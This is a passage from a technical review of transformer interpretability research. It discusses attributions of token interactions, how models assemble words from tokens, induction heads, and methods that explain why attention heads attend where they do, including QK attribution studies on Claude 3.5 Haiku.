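With Shapley values, the Metagame gives no new information about pairs, because Baniecki and colleagues prove that the two directions are always equal and add up to the order-2 Shapley-Taylor index. In "never fails to impress", that index was 5.33 for "never" and "fails" and −0.67 for "never" and "impress". Adding half of each to the −1 for "never" alone gives −1 + 2.67 − 0.33 ≈ 1.33, the Shapley value of "never". Similarly, the two directions of Meta-IG add up to an existing index called Sum of Powers. The framework's contribution is to extend such decompositions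 to methods that had none, including AttnLRP.

Attributions of attributions can also carry over the peculiarities of the underlying attribution method. Baniecki and colleagues trained a Transformer with 760 parameters to add and subtract integers from −9 to 9, and to predict the average result when a token is hidden. Subtracting −5 raises the result by 5. Neither the minus sign nor −5 should have much effect alone, since an unknown number averages about 0 and −5 is as likely to be added as subtracted. The two tokens should therefore have one joint effect of about +5. AttnLRP nevertheless gives the minus sign an attribution of −4.94. In the Metagame built on AttnLRP, the minus sign raises the attribution of −5 by 5.38, while −5 lowers the attribution of the minus sign by 1.95. These two values have opposite signs, although the model has only one joint effect and it is positive. They are useful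 for understanding AttnLRP, but would be a confusing account of how the model subtracts.

### Tests on language and images

Baniecki and colleagues applied the AttnLRP version of the Metagame to Gemma 3 language models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In each of 21 prompts, they marked two to four pairs of interacting tokens, then counted how many of these pairs ranked among the strongest interactions, with cutoffs of 15% or less. They found no significant differences between model sizes. One prompt asks whether a recipe with "honey butter" suits a vegan guest. AttnLRP ranked "recipe", "vegan" and "butter" highest, and the Metagame added a strong interaction between "honey" and "butter".

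They call this analysis a "qualitative showcase" and say that a rigorous comparison would need tests of faithfulness. Hand labels can measure only plausibility. Some of the interactions are also unsurprising, such as the one between "class" and "ify", two pieces of one word. The comparison with plain AttnLRP is also biased towards the Metagame, because the AttnLRP score for a pair is the absolute value of the sum of the two tokens' attributions. A pair with +5 and −5 therefore scores 0, however important both tokens are.

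The image tests have clearer right answers. The CLIP model scores how well a caption matches an image. Baniecki and colleagues combined four labelled photographs into a grid, for example of a fish, a koala, a balloon and a laptop, and named the objects in the caption. An explanation should link "koala" to the part of the grid that shows the koala. The score is the share of the total interaction strength that falls on correct pairs, and random guessing would score 0.25. In the Metagame, the players are the words and the attributions are for small image patches.

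With four objects and the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, a gradient-based attribution method called Grad-ECLIP scored 0.25, and its Metagame version scored 0.84. Grad-ECLIP produces one map of the image for the whole caption, and giving every word the same map puts exactly a quarter of the strength on correct pairs, so the increase is weak evidence of the Metagame's quality. FIxLIP and exCLIP, two slower methods designed for interactions, are a better comparison. They scored 0.79 and 0.86, so the Metagame version is about as good. Changing how the researchers hid words altered the Metagame methods' scores by at most 0.05.

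### A curvature score for each token

HETA also uses second derivatives, but its output is one score per token. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, designed it for left-to-right language models. The score of token $i$ for a predicted token is

$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i).$$

$M_i$ is the token's share of the attention flow that reaches the prediction, calculated by a form of rollout that accounts for the length of value vectors. $I_i$ measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change when token $i$ is masked. $S_i$ is the Hessian term, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights, normally 0.5 each.

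Pramanik and colleagues estimate their Hessian term by multiplying the Hessian by random vectors that are non-zero only in token $i$'s embedding, then keeping only the part of the result that belongs to token $i$. This measures how sharply the log-probability curves as that token's embedding changes. Although they say the term captures interactions between tokens, the estimate omits the second derivatives that involve two different tokens, which integrated Hessians relies on.

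The function $x_1 + x_1x_2^2$ shows the difference. At $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$, the second derivative is 0 for $x_1$ with itself, 4 for $x_2$ with itself and 6 for the two together. HETA's estimate would be 0 for $x_1$ and 4 for $x_2$, omitting the 6. A theoretical appendix to the paper instead defines the term as a sum over all tokens, which would give 6 for $x_1$ and 10 for $x_2$. Because these are sums of absolute values, they would still not show which other token was involved, or whether the interaction raised or lowered the output.

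In the paper's tests, the Hessian term helped only when combined with masking. The faithfulness error was 0.108 with equal weights, 0.179 without the Hessian term and 0.254 without the masking term. These results need some caution because HETA's reported scores on another measure are impossible. That measure is the share of attribution on the relevant evidence minus the share on an irrelevant passage, so it cannot exceed 1, but the reported scores range from 4.25 to 5.10.

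### Costs and blind spots compared with masking

Integrated Hessians can calculate the interactions between all pairs of inputs at once, whereas the older masking methods test each pair separately. Janizek and colleagues estimated that a sampled Shapley interaction index would take 1,000 hours for 1,000 examples with 500 inputs each. Their own method usually needs about 50 points along the path, and generally fewer than 300. On simulated data, it ranked the important pairs better than three other methods, though the paper is inconsistent on whether it also beat the Shapley index.

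Large language models reduce this advantage. If each token has an embedding of 4,096 numbers, a text of 512 tokens has about two million inputs and more than four trillion second derivatives. HETA avoids storing them by computing only the Hessian's products with a few vectors. It saves more time by splitting long texts into windows, which can miss interactions between distant tokens. Pramanik and colleagues report 455 seconds for 1,000 texts of 512 tokens on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. That is hard to reconcile with their algorithm, which masks every token separately and would need more than 1,100 masked runs per second on a single GPU to finish in that time.

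The Metagame computes attributions on masked inputs. Baniecki and colleagues calculate it exactly for fewer than 20 tokens. For longer prompts of $d$ tokens, they sample $32(d-1)$ combinations, so a 50-token prompt takes at least 1,568 masked versions, each with a separate attribution for up to 100 generated tokens. This takes little compute for CLIP captions of a few words, but a lot for a long prompt.

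Unlike SPEX, the gradient-based methods need access to the model's internals. Integrated Hessians evaluates the model only along one straight line from the baseline, scaling up all the embeddings together. It never runs the model with "good" intact and "not" absent, so its values generally cannot reproduce the joint effect from the four masked runs. It avoids texts with missing words, but the scaled-down embeddings along its path are no more natural. The Metagame depends on the choice of mask, as all masking methods do, and on the choice of attribution method.

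In their standard forms, neither integrated Hessians nor the Metagame can separate a three-way effect from pairwise ones. Suppose one model outputs $x_1x_2x_3$, another outputs $\frac13(x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3)$, and all three inputs are 1, so both models output 1. Meta-IG gives the same result for both models, with 0 for each individual input and 1/6 for each direction of each pair. Eight masked runs of each model would distinguish them, because the first model's only nonzero Möbius coefficient is 1, for the set of all three inputs, while the second has a coefficient of 1/3 for each pair.

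## How layers combine tokens into words and repeated patterns

Eight masked runs can show that three tokens affect an output only together, but not where in the network the model combines them. Researchers have traced two kinds of combination in detail, and both take more than one layer. They are detokenization, in which a model assembles a word from several tokens, and induction, in which it continues a pattern from earlier in the text.

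### Assembling words from their pieces

Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means north or east. In a left-to-right model, each position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions. The position of "astern" is therefore the first that can receive information from all four pieces, which makes it the natural place for a vector that represents the whole word.

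In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked for such vectors in four models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. Their main results are for Llama-2-7b, which has 32 layers. They took 10,000 words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens, keeping typical prefixes first and typical endings last. They then used a simple classifier to tell words from nonwords by the vector at the last token. Its accuracy was close to chance in the first few layers and reached 89% at layer 13. With the second-to-last token of longer words, accuracy reached only 61%, so the signal depends on the word being complete.

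Kaplan and colleagues also split single-token words artificially, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and checked which input embedding was closest to the vector at the last piece. At layer 15, the closest embedding was the original word's more than 80% of the time. Words that normally span several tokens have no single embedding, so the researchers inserted the last token's vector into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote the full word in 64% of cases. For 22.6% of words, it failed with vectors from every layer.

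Attention seems to gather the pieces of a split word first. In two-token words, the second token attends strongly to the first in the first two or three layers, and then this attention falls by up to 90%. MLPs then add vectors that resemble the whole word. When Kaplan and colleagues removed those MLP outputs, the share of split words they could read out fell from 85% to 18%, while removing random MLP outputs had little effect. This test is partly circular, because they removed the outputs that resembled the word and then checked whether the result still did. A test on capital cities is more informative. When country names were split into two tokens, the model named the right capital 88% of the time. This fell to 74% when random MLP outputs were removed and 41% when the outputs resembling the country name were removed.

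### What happens to the separate pieces

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, asked whether the last position also encodes the individual tokens. They trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to predict the token at a position and its neighbours from the vector at that position. At the last token of multi-token words and of names such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers, both for that token and for the ones before it. This drop did not occur for single-token names, where the probes identified the preceding token almost perfectly.

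They turned this "erasure" into a score for any sequence of $n$ tokens from position $p$ to position $q$. Let $\delta(t,i)$ be how much the probe's probability for the correct token at position $t+i$, read from position $t$, falls between layers 1 and 9. The score is

$$\psi = \frac{1}{1+2n}\Big(\delta(q,0) + \sum_{t=p}^{q}\;\sum_{i=-2}^{-1} s_{t,i}\,\delta(t,i)\Big),$$

where $s_{t,i}$ is 1 if position $t+i$ is inside the sequence and −1 if it is outside. Suppose that in "Cal", "g", "ary" the probability falls by 0.8 for every token inside the word and by 0.1 for every token before it. Four terms are inside and three outside, so the score is (3.2 − 0.3)/7 ≈ 0.41.

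On Wikipedia articles, 44.9% of the sequences that this score selected for Llama-2-7b were multi-token words or names, but they made up fewer than 2% of all the multi-token words and names in the text. For Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the selected sequences were words or names. Llama-3-8b has a vocabulary four times as large as Llama-2-7b's, and many of its high-scoring sequences were phrases such as "gold medalists".

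Models can often still recover the pieces of a word, so "erasure" is too strong a term if it suggests that they can't. Kaplan and colleagues' model could spell out most words from a single vector. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on names, using a trained prompt vector to make models write out a name from its last token's vector. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly, but only 9% of random three-token sequences. When the original text was also visible, the figure for names rose to 93%. The last token's vector therefore often identifies a name, but models also rely on the original text to spell it. The probes probably fail because the vector now represents the pieces only implicitly, through the identity of the whole word.

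### Which components do the combining

Kaplan and colleagues had mostly read vectors out, but Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used patching to find the components that combine tokens into words. They measured success by the cosine similarity between the last piece's vector near the end of the network and the vector of the same word as a single token. In Llama-2-7b, the similarity was 0.91 for "poor" split into "po" + "or", but only 0.48 for "error" split into "err" + "or".

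Because the two words share their second piece, any difference must come from what attention brings from the first. Busigin and Pinter copied the output of the network's second attention layer from the successful run into the failed one. Over thousands of such pairs, this closed 53% of the gap between the failed run and a good match for the successful run's word. Doing the same with ordinary word pairs, such as "the cat" and "a cat", closed only 6%. When two words shared their first piece instead, copying the attention output closed 1% of the gap, and copying the same layer's MLP output closed 53%. Attention therefore brings information about the first piece, and the MLP combines it with the second.

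Three heads accounted for most of the effect. One closed 17% of the gap and the other two closed 7%, but all three together closed 39%, more than their separate contributions combined.

Kaplan and colleagues describe the MLP as retrieving a stored word. Busigin and Pinter scaled the MLP's output up and down, found that the match changed smoothly, and concluded that the MLP could not be retrieving discrete entries. That inference is weak, since scaling down a retrieved vector would also change the match smoothly.

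Longer words take a few more layers. Two-piece words were largely complete by layer 2 (counting from 0) and six-piece words by layer 6, with the middle pieces relaying information from the first. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that models tend to assemble the beginnings of words before the full word. Busigin and Pinter found the same division between attention and MLPs in all twelve models they tested. Models that encode relative positions by rotating queries and keys needed one to five layers, while those that add a learned vector for each position needed five to ten. The experiment used only artificially split words, so it does not cover rare words and names that have no single-token form.

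Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, tested the extreme case of splitting text into single characters. Removing the direction of the word recovered from its characters lowered question-answering accuracy when the removal began in early layers, but had little effect when it began later. Blocking attention among a word's characters in the first five layers reduced recovery. The amount a model recovers does not predict how much accuracy it loses. At its best layer, Llama-3.2-3B recovered 56% to 71% of tokens and lost more than 30 points of accuracy, while Qwen2.5-7B recovered 51% to 55% and lost less than 10.

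### Induction, step by step

After "Mrs Dursley" has appeared in a text, a model that reads "Mrs" again can predict "Dursley" by repeating the earlier pattern. In general, after "A B … A" it predicts "B". Elhage and colleagues worked out how attention-only models with two layers do this for any tokens, even random ones.

The induction mechanism uses two attention heads to continue a repeated pattern, such as predicting B after the second A in "A B … A". In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and records that earlier token's identity at the current position. In the second layer, an induction head at the second A attends to the position where the recorded token is A, which is the position of B, and copies B as the prediction.

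| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A |
| Mark from the first head | none | "after A" | "after B" | "after C" |
| Matches a query for A | no | yes | no | no |

A single ordinary attention layer cannot do this, because the key at B depends only on B and its position, not on the token before it.

The matrices show how the heads connect. Write $W_{OV}^{(1)}$ for the OV part of the previous-token head and $W_{QK}^{(2)}$ for the QK part of the induction head. If the first head puts nearly all its weight on the previous token, the vector at position $j$ becomes roughly $x_j + x_{j-1}W_{OV}^{(1)}$. Leaving aside what the first layer adds at the current position $i$, the induction head's score is

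$$\text{score}_{ij} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\Big(x_i W_{QK}^{(2)} x_j^\top \;+\; x_i\, W_{QK}^{(2)} \big(W_{OV}^{(1)}\big)^{\!\top} x_{j-1}^\top\Big).$$

The second term compares the current token with the token *before* the source. If its matrix product gives high values when these two tokens are identical, the head attends to B. The head's own OV part must then raise the logit of whatever token the head attends to.

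Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the second head reads the first head's output through its keys. In Q-composition, the second head reads that output through its queries, which also changes where it attends. In V-composition, it moves content that the first head has already moved, so the pair acts like a single head. In the model the researchers analysed, the only substantial composition was through keys, and it involved only one first-layer head. They also used the share of positive eigenvalues to check whether the matrices for matching and copying both tend to map tokens to themselves. Every induction head passed, although this statistic is not a perfect test of copying.

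### How much induction heads explain

In larger models it is harder to trace the matrices, so researchers usually identify induction heads by their behaviour. They feed the model $N$ tokens and then the same $N$ tokens again. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the usual score,

$$\text{induction score} = \frac{a_{N+1,\,2} + a_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1},$$

which is the average weight from each repeated token to the token that followed its first occurrence.

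Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, which they defined as predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. Across 34 models, this difference rose abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (units of log-probability) early in training, during the same period that induction heads formed. One-layer models formed no induction heads and showed no abrupt rise.

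Two interventions made the case stronger for small models. One let each key mix in the previous token's key, which removes the need for a separate previous-token head. One-layer models then did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. The other was ablation, which showed that almost all in-context learning in small attention-only models came from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models and rated their evidence accordingly:

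| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

For large models, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" acknowledged that the formation of induction heads and the sudden improvement in in-context learning might have a common cause. Models might learn at that point in training to combine layers in general, which would enable induction heads and other mechanisms at once.

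Later ablations support a causal role for induction heads in somewhat larger models, at least on artificial tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on a synthetic sequence task, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. But other components matter too. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that in Pythia-70m, ablating the MLP in the same layer as the top induction head hurt copying more than ablating the head itself.

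Whether induction heads account for most in-context learning depends on how one defines in-context learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds that a different group, function-vector heads, which carry information about the task being demonstrated, drives the ability to pick up a task from a few examples. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating function-vector heads did more damage to learning from examples, while ablating induction heads did more damage to the loss-based measure that Olsson and colleagues had used.

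### Copying words instead of tokens

Some heads combine the two mechanisms and copy whole words. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, searched for these heads using words such as "waxwing", which has the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". They patched heads at the position just before the repeated "w" and measured the probability of "ax", two tokens ahead. If patching a head raises that probability, the head must carry information about more than the next token.

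Concept induction heads attend to the end of the coming word, while ordinary induction heads, or token heads, attend to its first token. Ablating the concept heads in Llama-2-7b made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but not at literal copying. With the token heads ablated, the model could no longer copy nonsense but could still copy English words. With 32 token heads ablated, it paraphrased sentences it was supposed to repeat. Two other models behaved similarly, but the effects of ablating token heads in Pythia-6.9b were less clear.

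Induction heads also differ in how much of a pattern they match. Researchers have studied this with sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that rewrite an internal vector as a sum of a few features, which are directions that each stand for something recognisable. In a two-layer model, one feature of the attention output is most active when "board" should come next by induction. A single head supplies nearly all of this feature's activation, mainly from earlier occurrences of "board", and patching shows that the feature depends on a previous-token head in the layer below.

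*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses sparse autoencoder features to explain why GPT-2 small has two induction heads in the same layer. The ten features most closely linked to each head suggest that one specialises in matches of at least two tokens, as in "A B C … A B", and the other mostly in shorter matches. This evidence isn't conclusive because it rests on an interpretation of a few features.

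### What one layer's attention map leaves out

In induction, a model completes the sequence A B … A with B. The second layer's attention map shows a link from the second A to B, but not why the head attends to B. The reason is in the first layer, where a link from B to the first A looks like routine attention to the previous token. Following value vectors through the layers can also miss this link. In the idealised two-head circuit, DecompX would credit B but not the first A, although the prediction depends on both. UNPACK can give the first A some credit through the keys.

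When a word is split into tokens, the attention pattern may be the same whether or not the model succeeds in combining them. When Busigin and Pinter patched only the attention patterns from "po" + "or" into "err" + "or", and did the same with similar pairs, almost nothing changed; the difference was in the value vectors.

In deeper layers, the token labels on an attention map can also be misleading, a specific case of the token-continuity problem. If a concept induction head attends to "ane" in "windowpane", the map shows a link to a meaningless fragment, but the head is copying a representation of the whole word. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) finds a similar dependence between layers when models copy names. The layers that extract the name are in the second half of the network, but they reliably succeed only if earlier layers have attended to the same position.

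## Explaining why a head attends where it does

Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a language model can predict "Sally" because some heads attend from the second "Aunt" back to "Sally". They attend there because of the query at the second "Aunt" and the key at "Sally", but the dot product combines everything relevant at both positions into one number. To split that number into parts, researchers first split the two residual vectors from which the query and key are computed.

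### Splitting a score into feature pairs

With $M = W_Q W_K^\top / \sqrt{d_k}$, the attention score for positions $i$ and $j$ is $x_i M x_j^\top$. This expression is bilinear, which means that it is linear in each vector when the other stays fixed. If both vectors are sums, the score is therefore a sum over all pairs of their parts. A sparse autoencoder provides such a sum:

$$x_i = \sum_m f_m(x_i)\, d_m + b + \varepsilon_i,$$

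where $f_m(x_i)$ is how active feature $m$ is at position $i$, $d_m$ is the feature's direction, $b$ is a bias that is the same at every position, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the error that the autoencoder leaves over. Multiplying out gives

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \sum_m \sum_n f_m(x_i)\, f_n(x_j)\; d_m M d_n^\top \;+\; \text{bias terms} \;+\; \text{error terms}.$$

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that $d_m M d_n^\top$, the potential for two features to attract or repel attention, depends only on the weights. The text determines how active the features are.

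In this invented example, two features are active at the second "Aunt" and two at "Sally". The table shows each pair's potential multiplied by the activities of its two features.

| | "Name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sally", activity 3 | "End of a sentence" at "Sally", activity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Aunt or uncle" at "Aunt", activity 2 | 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 3.0 | 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2 |
| "A name comes next" at "Aunt", activity 1 | 0.2 × 1 × 3 = 0.6 | −0.6 × 1 × 1 = −0.6 |

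The four terms add up to 3.2. If the bias and error terms add up to −0.2, the score is 3, and nearly all of it comes from one pair.

Mathematicians can also analyse $M$ without features. In *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, O'Desky (2026) studies the symmetric and antisymmetric parts of $M$ in trained models, but remarks that the link between such properties and language is poorly understood. Features make the terms readable because each feature has a description.

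The sum explains the score before the softmax, but a head's attention weights also depend on the scores of the other positions. If the only other position in the example has a score of 1, "Sally" gets a weight of 0.88. If that other score rises to 5, the weight on "Sally" falls to 0.12, although nothing in the table has changed. Some terms in the sum also have no effect on the weights. For example, a term that combines a feature at "Aunt" with the key-side bias adds the same amount to every position's score, so the softmax cancels it.

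A large term in an attention score can affect where a head attends less than its size suggests. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) injects a concept into a model's activations and splits the resulting change in attention scores into a term from the changed keys and a term from the changed queries. The two terms were of comparable size, but removing the key term altered the distribution of attention about three to seven times as much as removing the query term.

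In models that encode position by rotating queries and keys, the potential of a feature pair also depends on the distance between the two tokens. A list of the features at the two positions does not show this effect.

### Connecting attention to a prediction

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) made this sum part of a larger method for tracing predictions in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model developed by the researchers' employer, Anthropic. Their group had already developed attribution graphs, which show the features active on one prompt and how strongly each influences later ones, but these graphs treated attention weights as constants. For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the graph had a strong edge from "Sally" features to the output "Sally", which showed only that the model had copied the name from its earlier position.

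The new method adds two kinds of information. QK attributions are the terms of the sum above, sorted by size, for one head and one pair of positions. Head loadings identify which heads are worth examining, by dividing each edge of the graph among the heads that carry it. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$ one layer later, the loading of head $h$ is

$$a^h_{ts}\; f_s\, f_t\; \big(d_s W_V^h W_O^h\, d_t^\top\big),$$

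where $f_s$ and $f_t$ are the features' activities and $a^h_{ts}$ is the attention weight from the target's position to the source's. The bracket measures how far the head's OV part turns the source feature into the target feature. A head gets a high loading only if it attends to the source and also moves something the target responds to.

This calculation works only between neighbouring layers. In the older graphs, an edge could span many layers, and content could pass through any head or bypass them all at each layer. With 12 heads per layer, two features ten layers apart are connected by $13^{10}$ routes, about 140 billion, not counting the different token positions a route could pass through. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer. Each edge then crosses a single layer, and its attention part is a sum over that layer's heads.

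They considered training autoencoders on the outputs of attention layers or replacing those layers with interpretable substitutes, but both alternatives accumulated more error from layer to layer. The autoencoders at every layer have a different drawback. Influence that passes through an MLP is no longer linear, so an attribution may hold only for the prompt under study.

### What the heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku respond to

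On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carries the edges from "Sally" to the prediction. Their QK attributions combine two heuristics, a general search for names and a more specific search for names of aunts and uncles. To test the second one, Kamath and colleagues scaled down the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the keys of the heads with high loadings, about 3% to 10% of all heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. (They needed so many heads partly because later heads compensated for the ones they had changed.)

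This is good evidence because the intervention left the features intact in the residual stream and in the value vectors, so it could affect the answer only by changing where the chosen heads attended.

The first step of induction, in which "Sally" receives information that the previous token was "Aunt", also depended on meaning. The attention score came mainly from "first name" features at "Sally" and "title preceding name" features at "Aunt", which also respond to words like "Mr.". Kamath and colleagues left the role of position for future work, although it must matter when a text contains several titles.

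A longer version of the prompt, with "Aunt Mary Sue", shows that one attention score can have several independent causes. At the second "Mary", a "Mary" feature interacts with "token after 'Mary'" at "Sue", while "name of aunt/uncle" features at both positions interact with each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt/uncle", are weak. The score therefore depends on two separate conditions, so a complete description of the head must include both.

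In another case, Haiku completes the French version of "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand". Weakening the "opposite" features in the queries of the relevant heads made it output synonyms of "small" instead, such as "peu" and "faible".

#### Multiple choice

Kamath and colleagues also asked Haiku in what year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The older graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list but did not explain why the model chose that letter. QK attributions showed that the heads carrying this edge respond to "correct answer" features on the key side. Part of this response comes from the query-side bias, so these heads have some tendency to attend to correct answers in any context. The tendency is stronger when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer.

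The researchers then weakened the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B and injected them into option A or C, which changed the model's answer. But they could explain only part of how the model recognises 1945 as correct. The graph showed features for 1945 and for the end of the war, while the inputs from other tokens were absorbed into error terms.

#### Does "banana" fit "yellow"?

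When asked to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", Haiku answers "Yes", and with "red" it answers "No". One might expect the model to work out the colour of a banana and then compare it with the colour in the question. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence of that. They found two sets of heads that compare the two words directly, by attending from the colour back to "banana":

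- In concordance heads, the pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the attention score and the pair "red" and "banana" lowers it. When these heads attend to "banana", they write a feature for plausible properties of things, which leads to "Yes".
- In discordance heads, the signs are reversed. When these heads attend to "banana", they write a feature for discordant statements, which leads to "No".

The content at "banana" is fairly generic in both cases, including features for nouns after descriptions, but the heads that read it differ. A graph with frozen attention would trace opposite answers back to much the same source, without showing why the answers differed.

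Kamath and colleagues tested this account by changing the queries at "yellow" in both sets of heads, strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer flipped from "Yes" to "No" even when the changes were moderate. Scaling the output of a single head could also flip the answer. Flipping "No" to "Yes" through concordance heads took a stronger intervention than flipping "Yes" to "No" through discordance heads. The researchers suggest that a statement may have to pass several checks to count as correct, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it.

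The same heads seem to check arithmetic. For "18+5=23?", they attend from "23" to "5", and the score depends on a feature at "23" for numbers 5 apart. Replacing 5 with 6 flips the sign of the contributions to the two sets of heads. Here too, the model seems to test a property of the sum without first calculating it.

Kamath and colleagues do not know which kinds of properties these heads can check, or exactly what their OV parts convert into a verdict. The generic features at "banana" differed somewhat between the two prompts, but not in a way that explained the different verdicts. The method also cannot automatically find the positions a head could have attended to but did not, so researchers have to look for important inhibitory effects by hand.

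A team at Fudan University has since added interpretable units for attention to attribution graphs. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller open model.

### Finding a feature by contrast

QK attributions depend on the features that an autoencoder happens to have learned, and whatever it misses ends up in the error terms. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, work directly with queries and keys. The researcher chooses a property, such as belonging to the same category, and the method finds the directions in which a head compares it:

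1. For each query $q$, collect one key that matches it in the chosen property and one that does not, keeping everything else the same as far as possible.
2. Average the table of products $q^\top k$ over the matching pairs, and separately over the others.
3. Subtract the second average from the first:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q^\top k \mid \text{match}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q^\top k \mid \text{no match}\big].$$

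4. Apply a singular value decomposition, which writes $\Delta C$ as a sum of paired directions, one in query space and one in key space, in order of strength. The number of pairs needed to capture 99% of the squared entries is the number of dimensions the head uses for the property.

In a simple example, queries and keys each have two entries. The first is +1 for fruit and −1 for animals, and the second is some unrelated property. The product of the first entries is always 1 when the query and key belong to the same category and always −1 when they don't, so the difference between the two groups is 2. The unrelated property has the same distribution in both groups, so it cancels. $\Delta C$ therefore has a single non-zero entry, which correctly shows that the head compares categories along one dimension.

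Lee and colleagues first trained single heads on artificial data with two known properties. The method found the right number of dimensions for each property as long as both fit in the head's query and key vectors. When the properties needed more dimensions than the head had, the head mixed them, and the method no longer separated them correctly.

Some heads in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct pick out the members of a category from a list. Each of five categories, including fruits, animals and vehicles, took up one dimension of a five-dimensional space. Exchanging the keys' components in this space moved far more attention from, say, a fruit to an animal than the same exchange in five random dimensions did. Some attention stayed on the original item, so these heads must also use properties that the method had not isolated.

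A second experiment used prompts that put nine objects in nine boxes and asked which box held a particular object. A model can find the box by the object's identity or by the object's place in the order. In the heads Lee and colleagues examined, order usually took up two or three dimensions and identity nine or ten. Changing either component shifted some of the attention to another box, and changing both shifted most of it.

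Because attention scores are linear in the query, the same directions split each score into an order part, an identity part and a remainder. This split can reveal mistakes that the softmax hides, such as a head scoring a wrong box higher because of its order. The remainder indicates how much of the score order and identity don't explain. If the order and identity directions overlap, the split depends on which property the researcher removes first.

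The main limitation is that researchers have to know what to look for. The method would probably have confirmed that concordance heads compare colours with objects, but researchers would have had to think of that idea first. A head may also divide information differently from how people would. In the artificial task, heads with enough capacity split each property into smaller independent components.

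### Turning a head into rules

QK attributions and contrastive covariances explain attention on particular prompts or for particular properties. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, look for rules that predict what a head will do on any text. They take existing autoencoder features for the input to each attention layer of GPT-2 small, and train a new autoencoder on the output of every head. For an output feature with direction $u$, they calculate two numbers from the weights:

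$$\text{attention score}(q, k) = d_q W_Q W_K^\top d_k^\top, \qquad \text{value score}(k) = d_k W_V u^\top.$$

The first measures how strongly a query feature $q$ attends to a key feature $k$, and the second how much $k$ then activates the output feature. Together they give three types of rule:

| Type | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | High attention score, positive value score | "If", followed later by "then", activates a feature |
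| Absence | High attention score, negative value score | "://" followed by "com" activates a feature, unless the text contains "twitter" |
| Counting | Several keys compete or add up | A feature becomes more active when "games" occurs repeatedly |

Absence rules describe how positions compete for attention, which a list of feature pairs for a single link doesn't show. Suppose "speaks" attends to "Vancouver" with a score of 1 and to "Montreal" with a score of 2, and their value scores for an "English" feature are +1 and −1. If only "Vancouver" is present and gets all the attention, the head contributes +1 to the feature. If both cities are present, their attention weights are 0.27 and 0.73, and the contribution falls to −0.46. Someone who looked only at texts that activate the feature would see "Vancouver" but miss that "Montreal" suppresses it.

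There are too many pairs of features to test them all. For each output feature, Friedman and colleagues keep the 100 keys with the highest value scores and the 100 best queries for each key. They rank the resulting 10,000 pairs either by their weights or by a gradient that measures each pair's effect on a small sample of text. With fewer rules, the gradient ranking identified more of the cases where a feature was active, but it also produced more false alarms.

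About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe a majority of the features well. The fit was worse in later layers, which also needed more rules. The test was fairly lenient, because the rules only had to distinguish a feature's 100 strongest activations from 100 texts where it was completely inactive. The test excluded weak activations, which are probably harder to predict.

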